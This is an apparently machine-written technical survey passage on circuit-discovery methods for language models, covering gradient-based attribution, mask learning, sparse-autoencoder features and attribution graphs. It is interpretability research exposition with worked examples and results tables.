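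EAP-IG was still a clear improvement on EAP. Hanna and colleagues tested both on six tasks in GPT-2 small, scoring a circuit 1 if it matched the full model and 0 if it did no better than the model on corrupted prompts. EAP failed most on subject–verb agreement, in which the model has to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb. Its circuits for this task were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. EAP scored the edge from the token encoding to the first MLP layer too low, although the task depends on it. It also selected many heads that received no input from the rest of the circuit. When the team removed these heads, the circuits of 100 and 200 edges had no edges left.

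On IOI, however, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 with logit difference as the metric, while circuits based on exact patching quickly passed 0.8. Using gradient estimates clearly made the circuits less faithful in this case.

EAP-IG had an advantage over EAP because it was better at identifying the top few dozen edges and its scores always correlated more strongly with the exact effects, with a correlation above 0.8 on every task. Its estimates were not consistently closer to the exact effects than EAP's, and its ranking of all edges agreed less with the exact ranking. But most edges outside the top few dozen barely matter, so errors in their order do little harm. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that EAP-IG still returns significantly different circuits when researchers resample the prompts.

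Integrated gradients is also closely related to methods that learn an on/off switch for each component. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single step of its switch training gives, on average, a weighted form of integrated gradients. Further steps can then correct the scores based on how the partly masked model performs.

### Changing the backward pass

Relevance patching (RelP) takes a different approach: it keeps the single backward pass of attribution patching but alters what that pass computes. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, took the rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for tracing a network's output back to its inputs. There are four rules for the nonlinear parts of a transformer:

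- Before each layer, the model divides the stream vector by a measure of how spread out its numbers are. RelP treats this divisor as a constant.
- Common activation functions in MLP layers multiply a number $x$ by a gate that depends on $x$. RelP freezes the gate at its current value.
- In attention, it freezes the attention pattern, so that a head's output becomes a fixed weighted sum of the information it copies.
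- Where the model multiplies two computed quantities, RelP halves the gradient through the product.

The last rule prevents double counting. If the two quantities are 3 and 4, their product is 12, but multiplying each by its gradient gives 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Halving the gradients reduces the total to 12.

The gate rule also works on the earlier example. We can write $\min(a, 1)$ as $a$ times a gate, which is 0.5 at $a = 2$. With the gate frozen, the predicted change is (−2) × 0.5 = −1, which is correct. But if the replacement value were 1 instead of 0, the predicted change would be −0.5 and the true change would be 0. RelP uses a line through the origin instead of the tangent, so it can also be wrong.

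To compare the methods, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used 100 pairs of IOI prompts in eight models and calculated the correlation between each method's estimates and the exact effects. These are four of the models, with attribution patching first and RelP second in each cell:

| Model | Attention outputs | MLP outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 | 0.75 → 0.97 |
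| GPT-2 large | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 | 0.74 → 0.85 |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 | 0.39 → 0.77 |
| Qwen2, 7B | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 | 0.23 → 0.55 |

In GPT-2 large, attribution patching's estimates for MLP outputs were essentially unrelated to the true effects, and RelP almost completely corrected them. These experiments didn't use the attention rule, and only the Qwen2 and Gemma 2 models needed the halving rule, so the gains in GPT-2 come from freezing the normalisation and the gates. RelP did much less well on the largest model, Qwen2 with 7 billion parameters. A high correlation also doesn't show that the estimates are the right size, since estimates that were all double the true effects would still correlate perfectly with them.

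RelP needs suitable rules for each architecture, whereas ordinary gradients work on any differentiable model. But RelP takes less computation than integrated gradients with ten steps, and its circuits of neurons or learned features were about as faithful on subject–verb agreement in a 70-million-parameter model.

### Measuring and correcting the error

RelP's rules target nonlinearities at particular places in the model. Zhang and Wang argue that most of attribution patching's error arises elsewhere, in the way the rest of the network responds to the change. They start from the next term of the Taylor series. With $\delta = a' - a$,

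$$m(a + \delta) - m(a) = \nabla m(a) \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^{\top} H \delta + \text{remainder}.$$

The Hessian $H$ contains the second derivatives, which describe how the slopes change as the activation changes. For example, if $m(a) = a^2$ and $a$ moves from 2 to 0, the true change is −4. The slope at 2 is 4, so attribution patching predicts 4 × (−2) = −8. The second-order term is ½ × 2 × (−2)² = 4, and adding it gives the true change of −4.

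Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the patched neuron's own activation function is a poor estimate of this term. Across three models, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times larger than the neuron's and almost uncorrelated with it. Corrections based on the neuron's curvature produced errors of more than 750%, far worse than making no correction.

The method computes the network's curvature directly. The full Hessian would be far too large to store, but the correction needs only the Hessian's product with $\delta$, which a program can get by differentiating the gradient again in the direction of the patch. For all components together, this took 2.8 times as long as attribution patching on a 410-million-parameter model.

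The correction doesn't help with $\min(a, 1)$, whose second derivative at $a = 2$ is also 0. For large patches, Zhang and Wang divide the path into several steps and apply the correction at each one. If the function is smooth enough, the error bound shrinks with the square of the number of steps.

They tested the method on fourteen combinations of model and task, with models from 124 million to 9 billion parameters. In the IOI prompts they swapped names, and in the other tasks they replaced one token with a random one. The output measure was the log-probability of the correct next token. For the five components with the largest true effects, they calculated the average error as a percentage of the range of true effects:

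| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, factual completion | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

A single correction reduced the error in thirteen of the fourteen cases. The exception was Pythia-410M on IOI, where the patches were so large that the second-order term overshot and more than doubled the error. Factual completion was difficult for every method. On a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the five-step correction left an error of 40.7%, and integrated gradients with ten steps for each head left 40.6%, even though integrated gradients becomes exact as the number of steps grows. With the same number of backward passes, the two methods tied on seven of nine tasks, and the five-step correction was more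 accurate on the other two.

The correction's main advantage is speed on large models, where it took 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours per task. This speed relies on computing the product for all components at once. Because that product uses all the changes together, it also includes interactions between components, so it isn't quite the second-order effect of replacing each one alone.

In GPT-2 small, attribution patching underestimated the effect of one layer 4 attention head on IOI by a factor of 4.4. The head had the seventh-largest true effect, but attribution patching ranked it 27th. The correction moved it up to 12th and increased the number of true top ten heads that the method recovered from eight to nine. The ranking of all 144 heads hardly changed, so the correction mainly helped near the cut-off that decides which heads enter the circuit.

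Estimation errors can also distort comparisons of circuit size between ordinary models and models trained to be interpretable. Attribution patching's error ranged from 7% to 69% across the fourteen cases, so the same estimator can be accurate in one model and poor in another. When edges are ranked less accurately, a circuit usually needs more of them to reach the same faithfulness. If training for interpretability makes a model's responses more linear, some of the apparent reduction in circuit size could come from better estimates.

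### Correcting estimates with exact measurements

Another option is to patch a few components exactly and use the results to correct the remaining estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, observed that on any one prompt, the errors of many components tend to have the same sign. Their method measures a representative sample of components, finds the median error, and shifts all the unmeasured estimates by that amount. It uses the remaining exact measurements on the components with the largest estimates.

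With 256 measurements per layer, this reduced the average error for neurons in a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model by 17% to 26% compared with a strong alternative that used the same running time only to check the largest estimates. The sample has to be representative. When the team instead used the median error of the largest components to shift the rest, the error increased in eight of nine settings.

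A component's error also tends to recur across prompts for the same task. Corrections learned from earlier prompts cut the error in average effects on factual completion by 75% to 79%. But the same procedure increased the error by 52% on IOI in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, probably because the measured components were unrepresentative.

### Keeping token positions separate

Adding up an edge's scores over all token positions can also distort the ranking, because positive and negative scores can cancel. Haklay and colleagues compared the top 1% of edges for IOI in GPT-2 small with and without this cancellation. The two lists differed in 17.1% of their edges, compared with 3.9% for lists made by the same method from different samples of prompts.

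The position-aware version of EAP needs a new kind of edge, because the usual formula assumes that the sender and receiver are at the same position, while attention moves information between positions. For each head, the method replaces a single query, key or value vector with its corrupted version, recalculates the head's output, and multiplies the change in output by the gradient at that point. It therefore calculates the change inside the head exactly and estimates only the effect on the rest of the model. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) applies the method to language models that grade text, using the average predicted rating as the output measure.

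Token positions also may not match across prompts of different lengths. The fifth token may be a verb in one prompt and part of a name in another. Haklay and colleagues divide each prompt into labelled spans and add up the scores within each span. In the greater-than task, for example, "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another are both labelled as the subject. A language model can write and apply these labels, and the resulting circuits were about as faithful as those based on human-designed labels.

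## Learning which parts to remove

The searches described so far mostly score edges one at a time, so they can miss interactions between them. Mask learning addresses this by giving every node or edge a switch and training all the switches together, while the model's weights stay fixed.

### Switches that gradients can adjust

Gradient descent works through small changes, so it can't train a switch that is only ever on or off. The usual solution is to relax each switch into a dial $\alpha_k$ that can take any value from 0 to 1. If edge $k$ normally carries $a_k$ and its replacement value is $a'_k$, the edge now carries

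$$\alpha_k a_k + (1 - \alpha_k)\, a'_k .$$

For example, if the normal value is 4 and the replacement is 1, a dial at 0.7 gives 3.1. Training then minimises the error on the task plus a penalty on the number of switches left on:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\, \alpha \sim p_\theta}\big[ L\big(M^{\alpha}(x),\, t(x)\big) \big] + \lambda \sum_k P(\alpha_k \neq 0).$$

Here $M^\alpha$ is the model with its dials set to $\alpha$, and $L$ is the error relative to a target $t(x)$, which can be the correct answer or the full model's own output. The weight $\lambda$ is the penalty for keeping an edge. At $\lambda = 0.001$, an edge is worth keeping only if it lowers the error by more than about 0.001.

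The dials are random in this formula because a fixed dial could settle at 0.4, which corresponds to no circuit at all. Most methods draw each dial from a "hard concrete" distribution, which Louizos and colleagues introduced in 2017, and train the distribution's parameter $\theta_k$:

$$S_k = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log \frac{U_k}{1-U_k} + \theta_k\right)\right), \qquad \alpha_k = \min\big(1, \max(0,\, 1.2\, S_k - 0.1)\big).$$

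$U_k$ is a random number between 0 and 1, $\beta$ is a fixed constant, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1. The second formula stretches that range slightly and then clips the result to between 0 and 1, so a dial often lands on exactly 0 or 1. With $\beta = 2/3$ and $\theta_k = 0$, a dial is fully off 17% of the time, fully on 17% of the time, and in between otherwise. Raising $\theta_k$ to 4 makes it fully on 92% of the time.

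*Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) describes using a threshold after training to set each continuous mask value to on or off. The resulting circuit differs slightly from the network that training optimised, so its performance needs a separate check.

### Subnetwork probing

*Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (Cao, Sanh and Rush, 2021) used this technique to study what the language model BERT had learned about grammar. Researchers usually study such questions with a probe, a small network trained to read some property from the model's activations, but a probe may learn the task itself. Cao and colleagues instead looked for a part of BERT that could already do most of the task. They put switches on weights or whole neurons, set whatever was switched off to zero, and trained the switches on the correct labels. They still had to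 train a new output layer, because BERT has no built-in way to label words.

With switches on neurons, the method reached 86.9% on dependency parsing (working out which words depend on which), compared with 76.7% for a standard probe. It also did better than the probe at tagging parts of speech and recognising names. The subnetworks for tagging lay mostly in BERT's lower layers, with those for parsing higher up and those for names higher still, in line with earlier studies.

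In 2023, Conmy and colleagues used node switches to search for circuits and got worse results than with ACDC. Later methods put the switches on edges.

### Edge Pruning

In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) gave every edge a switch and replaced removed edges with activations from a counterfactual prompt. They measured error as the KL divergence between the pruned model's output and the full model's.

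With edge switches, two receivers may get different versions of the same sender's output, and a single shared residual stream can't hold both. The program therefore stores every component's output separately and assembles each receiver's input from the stored outputs, which takes more memory.

Bhaskar and colleagues set a target for the share of edges to remove instead of a fixed penalty per edge, and they adjust the penalty during training to push the circuit towards that target. With switches only on edges, training tended to stall with too many edges left, so they added a switch for each node that cuts all its outgoing edges at once. For the final rounding, they take the average switch value as the share of edges to keep and search for the threshold that gives this share.

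They compared the method with ACDC and EAP on IOI sentences from 30 templates, using prompts outside the training set to score the circuits. Each circuit left out about 96.6% of GPT-2 small's edges:

| Method | KL divergence, 200 examples | Time | KL divergence, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | not run | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
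| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

According to Bhaskar and colleagues, choosing between the two names at random gives a divergence of 0.69, so both older methods did worse than random choice. Edge Pruning's advantage was much smaller on easier tasks, such as IOI with a single template, and the comparison didn't include EAP-IG. Edge Pruning also exactly recovered the known circuits of two small transformers that a compiler had built from programs.

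The method works on much larger models too. Bhaskar and colleagues applied it to CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.9 million edges, on a task that asks for the value of expressions such as "(not False) and True". They searched for one circuit with instructions in the prompt and another with three worked examples instead:

| Prompt | Edges in circuit | Circuit accuracy | Full model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
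| Instructions | 1,041 | 79.25% | 82% |
| Worked examples | 1,464 | 87.25% | 89.25% |

The circuits share 653 edges, about 63% of the smaller one, which suggests that the model uses much of the same machinery for both prompts. The instruction circuit was about as accurate as the full model, but it gave the same answer only 90% of the time. Each search took about 35 hours on 32 data-centre GPUs. A circuit with more than a thousand edges is also still hard for a person to interpret, and the team suggested a role for only two of its attention heads.

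The result also depends partly on chance. Bhaskar and colleagues repeated the search in GPT-2 small from twelve random starting points. The circuits for each task had nearly the same size and faithfulness, but any two of them typically shared only about half to two-thirds of their combined edges. The team suspects that some edges are redundant. They also removed individual circuit edges from both the circuit and the full model. Edges that mattered to the model also mattered to the circuit, but some edges mattered only to the circuit, possibly because it no longer had the model's backups for them.

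### Training the replacement value as well

A counterfactual prompt has to match the original almost token by token, which is difficult for many behaviours. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose a replacement that needs no second prompt. They distinguish two ways that replacing a component's activation can do harm. Deletion removes information that the model needs, and only this harm shows how much the component matters. Spoofing adds misleading information, for example by making later components behave as if the prompt had contained a different name.

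To reduce spoofing, they replace the component's activation with the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\, L\big(M_a(x),\, M(x)\big),$$

where $M_a$ is the model with the component fixed at $a$. Any replacement that carries no information about the prompt causes at least as much error on average. Zero and the mean are constants, so they can't beat the best constant. A value drawn from an unrelated prompt gives an average of the errors of many constants, and an average can't be lower than its smallest member. For the median head or MLP layer in GPT-2 small on IOI, optimal ablation increased the error by only 33% as much as mean ablation and 11% as much as zero ablation. By this measure, most of the apparent damage from the older methods was spoofing.

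In a circuit search, the best constants depend on which other parts are missing. ACDC would have to retrain them for every candidate circuit, but mask learning can train constants and switches together. Mueller and colleagues use a simpler version in their benchmark. They optimise the constants before the search starts, minimising the error on the task's actual text instead of the difference from the full model's output.

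Li and Janson also introduced uniform gradient sampling, a new way to sample the dial values. Each edge has an estimated probability $\theta$ of belonging to the circuit. On each example, its dial takes a random value between 0 and 1 with probability $\theta(1-\theta)$, and is otherwise fully on or fully off. An undecided edge at $\theta = 0.5$ gets an intermediate value 25% of the time, compared with 9% for an edge at 0.9. Training updates $\theta$ using only the slopes at these intermediate values. As in integrated gradients, averaging these slopes estimates the full effect of switching an edge. But here the other edges' settings keep changing, so an edge's score reflects many possible circuits.

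With counterfactual replacements, the method found a 385-edge circuit for IOI that had a KL divergence of 0.22. The smallest ACDC circuit with a comparable divergence had about twice as many edges. For circuits of 1,000 edges, optimal ablation gave a divergence 32% lower than with counterfactual values and 62% lower than with means.

Optimal ablation also makes manually found circuits compare better with learned ones. With the other ablation methods, learned circuits smaller than the manual IOI circuit had a divergence at least 84% lower. With optimal ablation, the best learned circuit of equal size had a divergence only 29% lower. Li and Janson take this as evidence that spoofing had unfairly penalised the manual circuit. But trained constants might also narrow the gap by helping any circuit of that size, good or bad.

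"Optimal Ablation for Interpretability" acknowledges that optimal ablation could activate mechanisms the model doesn't normally use for the task. The paper considers this unlikely for complex tasks, since a model would waste capacity by maintaining many dormant mechanisms. The backup name movers in GPT-2 small weaken this argument, because some of them contribute almost nothing until other heads are removed.

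### The pruning algorithm for weight-sparse models

Gao and colleagues needed a search that could handle single neurons and channels, and they put switches on nodes because this takes less computation than switching edges. Each switch applies to every prompt and token position. It has a number $\tau_i$ between −1 and 1, and is fully on when $\tau_i$ is positive and fully off otherwise. Switching a node off freezes its activation at its average over the pretraining data.

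This step function is flat everywhere except at zero, so its true gradient would never move a switch. The algorithm uses the step function in the forward pass and substitutes the slope of a sigmoid in the backward pass. With the sigmoid's width at its initial setting, this slope is 0.25 at $\tau_i = 0$ and 0.20 at either end of the range. Every switch keeps receiving a gradient, so a node that has been turned off can come back on. The substitute gradient is biased, but each forward pass runs a real circuit in which every node is either fully on or fully off.

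A search has four stages:

1. Start the switches slightly above zero, so that nearly all nodes are on.
2. Train them to minimise the cross-entropy on the correct answer plus a constant times the number of nodes that are on.
3. Search for the number of nodes at which the circuit just reaches the target loss, normally 0.15. This number sometimes differs a lot from the one at the end of training.
4. Fit a scale and a shift for the circuit's output logits, because rounded circuits often have the wrong level of confidence.

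The last stage can decide whether a circuit passes. If only two tokens compete and the correct one leads by 1 logit, its probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31. Doubling the logits raises the probability to 88% and lowers the loss to 0.13 without changing the circuit's nodes. Gao and colleagues write that they aren't sure this correction is justified in general.

The team prefers the pretraining average to counterfactual values because a search that uses counterfactual values misses any component that behaves identically on both prompts. In one of the team's tasks, the model has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. Both prompts in each pair use the same variable name, so the search would miss the nodes that copy the name to where the model needs it. In early experiments, counterfactual values made it much easier to get good scores, but the circuits were less satisfying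 on inspection. Ideally, the team would use a stricter test than mean ablation. An irrelevant node could then take any value that occurs in pretraining without affecting the result.

The algorithm found much smaller circuits at every target loss than ranking nodes by gradient attribution did. The researchers couldn't improve on their method by using hard concrete switches. The algorithm still leaves some nodes that have almost no effect, and the researchers removed these by hand before interpreting a circuit.

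### What a mask can build

The four methods differ in what they switch, what they put in its place and what they train towards:

| Method | Parts with switches | Replacement | Training target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subnetwork probing (Cao and colleagues) | Weights or neurons | Zero | Correct label |
| Edge Pruning (Bhaskar and colleagues) | Edges, with extra switches for nodes | Counterfactual value | Full model's output |
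| Uniform gradient sampling (Li and Janson) | Edges | Several, including a trained constant | Full model's output |
| Node pruning (Gao and colleagues) | Neurons and channels | Pretraining average | Correct answer |

Training on the correct answer rewards a mask for solving the task, even if the full model solves it differently or can't solve it at all. Suppose head A adds 2 to the logit difference and head B subtracts 2. The full model gives both answers equal logits, but a mask that removes B leaves a circuit that picks the correct answer. In IOI, the same objective favours removing the negative name movers, even though they contribute to GPT-2 small's behaviour.

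Many thousands of switches allow vastly more combinations, and some work even in networks that have learned nothing. In these cases, choosing what to remove is itself a form of training. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) describes a subnetwork of an untrained image classifier that matched the accuracy of a smaller trained one. *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2021) reports similar subnetworks for translation. One with word encodings from a trained model but otherwise random weights reached 98% of a small trained transformer's score on a German–English benchmark.

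Cao and colleagues checked for this by repeating their search on BERT with randomly reset weights. Parsing accuracy fell from 86.9% to 39.8%, so most of the ability came from what BERT had learned. Tagging accuracy fell only from 93.4% to 71.5%, though the newly trained output layer may account for some of what remained. This kind of control shows how much a mask can achieve without a learned mechanism, but not whether a particular circuit is the one the trained model uses. A replication titled *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* presents evidence that circuits found in weight-sparse models can differ from the ones those models use.

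Using the full model's output as the target removes the incentive to outperform the model. In the example with A and B, removing B would be penalized because it would change the output. But if a third head, C, adds 1, the full model's logit difference is 2 − 2 + 1 = 1, and C alone also gives 1, so a mask could discard A and B and still match the output perfectly. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore warn that even a perfectly faithful circuit can misrepresent the model's computation.

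### Inferring connections without intervening

CircuitLasso, which Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, avoids masks and replacements altogether. It runs the model normally on many prompts, records the activations, and predicts each component's activation from those of earlier components using linear regression:

$$\hat{A} = \arg\min_A \; \| X - A^{\top} X \|_F^2 + \lambda \| A \|_1 .$$

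Each row of $X$ holds one component's activations across the prompts, and $A_{ij}$ is the weight of component $i$ in the prediction for component $j$. The first term is the total squared prediction error. The second adds up the absolute values of the weights, which drives most of them to exactly zero. The nonzero weights become the circuit's edges. Weights from later components to earlier ones are fixed at zero.

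Because this problem is convex, a solver can't get stuck in a poor local solution, as mask learning can. The method also needs no backward passes. Yin and colleagues tested it on 17 small transformers with known circuits. On average, its circuits had 3.16 missing or extra edges, compared with 2.98 for EAP-IG and 3.61 for EAP. It took 16 seconds per model, a third of EAP-IG's time. They didn't compare it with mask learning.

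The saving means giving up causal evidence. If an unrecorded component drives two recorded ones, the regression may draw an edge between them even though neither affects the other. Yin and colleagues found an apparent case in GPT-2 small, using features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. The regression linked a feature for hunger and thirst to a later one for words ending in "-self", probably because the two often occur in the same sentences. Yin and colleagues therefore present the edges as a map of dependencies and caution against reading the weights as causal effects. Mask learning, unlike the regression, at least tests whether the selected parts can produce the behaviour.

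## Choosing the units: heads, learned features or neurons

Every search method, whether it patches activations, estimates effects or trains switches, returns a list of model parts. How much the list explains depends on whether those parts are heads, learned features or neurons.

Suppose a circuit for subject–verb agreement contains an edge from the fifth MLP layer to the eighth. For a prompt like "The keys on the cabinet", the edge shows that the model needs some information the fifth layer passes to the eighth. That information might be that the subject is plural, that a phrase has begun between the subject and the verb, or both. One MLP layer in Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons, and a circuit of whole layers treats them all as a single node.

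Heads are smaller, but they raise the same problem. Wang and colleagues needed separate experiments to learn what each class of heads in the IOI circuit does, and Bhaskar and colleagues could suggest a role for only two heads in their CodeLlama circuit. Even a well-supported role may hold for only one task. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues point out in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) that large components play many unrelated roles across different kinds of text. A head that copies names in IOI sentences may do something else in a Python file. Circuits of heads and MLP layers therefore reveal little about a computation beyond where it happens.

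### Circuits of learned features

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built circuits from the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead. An SAE takes an activation vector $x$ from one place in the model and rewrites it in two steps:

$$f = g\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The function $g$ sets most of the numbers in $f$ to zero. The few that remain are the active features, and the second step approximates $x$ by adding up one fixed vector for each of them. Training rewards a close approximation with few active features. The dictionary usually has many more features than $x$ has dimensions. In one public set for Llama 3.1 8B, each SAE has eight features per dimension, or 32,768 in total. Researchers hope that concepts that overlap in the model's activations will each get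 their own feature.

The SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is never perfect, so Marks and colleagues write the activation as $x = \hat{x} + \varepsilon$ and keep the error $\varepsilon$ as an extra node. For example, if a layer outputs (2.0, 1.0) and the SAE reconstructs (1.8, 1.1), the error node carries (0.2, −0.1). With the error included, the model behaves exactly as before. The search can then score every feature and error node with integrated gradients and keep the highest-scoring ones.

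The circuit in *Sparse Feature Circuits* for subject-verb agreement across a relative clause, as in "The athlete that the managers like", can be read as a short procedure. Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect the start of the relative clause, and later ones promote singular or plural verb forms. The diagram on the paper's project page shows a separate count of error nodes for each group, because these nodes are also part of the circuit.

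Readable units also allow repairs that would be hard with whole heads. In SHIFT, a technique from Marks and colleagues, a person inspects the features that a classifier relies on and ablates those that seem irrelevant to its task, which makes the classifier generalise better. The team also ran the search without supervision and produced thousands of circuits for behaviours that another program had identified.

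The weak point of SAE features is the reconstruction error, the part of the activations that the SAE fails to capture. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated the effect of replacing the residual stream at one layer with an SAE's reconstruction, without adding the error back. Next-token prediction usually fell to the level of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. A feature circuit needs SAEs at many layers at once, which could degrade prediction further. Adding the errors back prevents this damage but leaves their contribution uninterpreted.

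### Attribution graphs

SAE features are also hard to trace through MLP layers. Every MLP neuron applies a nonlinear function, so how much a feature in one layer affects a feature in a later one depends on everything else the neurons between them receive. A transcoder removes this obstacle because it imitates the MLP layer's computation, whereas an SAE only re-expresses an activation. The transcoder predicts the layer's output from its input, using a few active features.

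Ameisen and colleagues used a variant called a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones:

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}\, x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell}_{\text{dec}}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

Here $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^\ell$ holds the feature activations and $\hat{y}^\ell$ is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU outputs zero below a threshold and leaves larger values unchanged. The largest transcoders had 10 million features for a small 18-layer model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model in public use at the time.

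An attribution graph describes how a model arrived at one output token on one prompt. Building it takes five steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, its normalisation divisors and the active transcoder features.
2. Substitute the transcoder's output for each MLP layer's output, and add an error term that makes up the difference on this prompt.
3. Freeze the attention patterns and the divisors at their recorded values.
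4. Calculate the direct influence of every active feature, input token and error term on every later feature and on the output.
5. Prune the nodes and edges that contribute little to the output.

After the third step, a feature's own threshold is the only nonlinearity left, so each feature's input is a plain sum. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ is $A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$, the source's activation times the total weight of all the linear routes between them. If one source has activation 2 and weight 0.6, another has activation 1 and weight 0.5, and an error node adds 0.3, the target's input is 1.2 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 2.0.

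For pruning, the program takes absolute values and rescales the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. The three sources above then supply 60%, 25% and 15%. If the target in turn supplies half of the output's input, the first source accounts for 30% of the output along this route. Summing over routes of every length gives the total influence:

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I,$$

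where $A$ is now the matrix of rescaled edges. The program keeps the nodes with the most influence on the output. On one acronym prompt, a lenient threshold left 236 nodes, and the team's default left 55. A score for how much of the input to important nodes the graph accounts for fell from 0.87 to 0.70. More typical pruned graphs still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so the researchers sort related features into groups by hand.

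In one of their examples, the 18-layer model has to finish the acronym of a made-up organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group, after the opening "N". It answers "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" feed into others that promote each word's first letter in the right position, and these feed into a feature that promotes "DAG".

The graph describes a model with some parts replaced, so Ameisen and colleagues test its predictions on the original model by changing features and measuring the effects. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses one set of features for the last digit and another for the approximate size of the answer. When the team reversed the features for a number ending in 6, the model confidently answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added two numbers ending in 9 but kept the tens digit. Reversing the features for a number ending in 9 gave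 91, though by the same reasoning the answer should have been 92. The effects of such changes were usually in the direction the graph predicted, and the graph's influence scores between pairs of features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects.

### What the graphs leave out

The transcoder's mistakes are one limit. The team tested it on prompts that the original 18-layer model got right with less than 80% confidence. When the transcoder replaced the model's MLP layers with no error terms, the most likely next token stayed the same on half of these prompts. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%. In a graph, these mistakes appear as error nodes, which influence other nodes but have no inputs of their own. *what is the functional role of sae errors*, a LessWrong post, describes them as "inherently uninterpretable". Error nodes can dominate a graph.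 Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, which it refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so nobody could trace where the refusal came from.

Attention is a larger gap, because a graph built with frozen attention patterns can't explain why a head attends where it does. If a prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", the graph shows the earlier "Sally" leading to the prediction "Sally". It doesn't show that the model looked back at "Sally" because the word before it matched the current one. Older methods explain this case, which is ordinary induction, and Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method may be a step backwards here. Similarly, the graph for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War shows that the model answered "B" because it attended to option B, but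 not how it recognised 1945 as correct. A model trained to use few attention links, like those of Draye and colleagues, would leave fewer links to explain.

Each graph also describes only one prompt. The team wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them, because the transcoder had split the concept into narrower ones. Larger transcoders tended to split concepts further. Two prompts can therefore produce graphs with different nodes even if the model handles them in the same way. Graphs also omit inactive features, although the model may give an answer because a feature was suppressed. For example, features for familiar names switch off the model's features for declining to answer.

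Finally, the substituted model may compute the right activations in a different way from the original. For a prompt that required completing an analogy about Copenhagen, a graph built from single-layer transcoders showed a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each feeding the next. The cross-layer version collapsed the chain into features in the first layer, which is easier to read, but the original model may have worked through the chain. When the team made the same change in both models, the effects were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

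### Why researchers gave up on neurons

Researchers accepted all these complications of learned features because most believed that the simpler unit, the neuron, was unusable. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. In that study, a rater scored the neurons of a one-layer language model for interpretability on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0. In the same year, OpenAI used a language model to write explanations of neurons and found that about 1.7% were interpretable by its most generous measure.

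In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained simple classifiers to predict, from only $k$ neurons, whether the text had some property, such as being in French. By varying $k$, they could estimate how many neurons a property is spread over. Later writers cite this work as evidence that single neurons fire on many unrelated inputs.

These findings fit the superposition hypothesis, under which circuits of neurons should be large and untidy. Ameisen and colleagues included neurons in their comparison, setting all activations below a threshold to zero, and found that transcoders did substantially better on every measure tested.

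### A neuron circuit for subject–verb agreement

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons between SAE features and "neurons" tested the wrong activations. These comparisons often used the MLP layer's output, which has the same dimension as the residual stream, rather than the layer's actual neurons, which come one step earlier, before the down-projection matrix.

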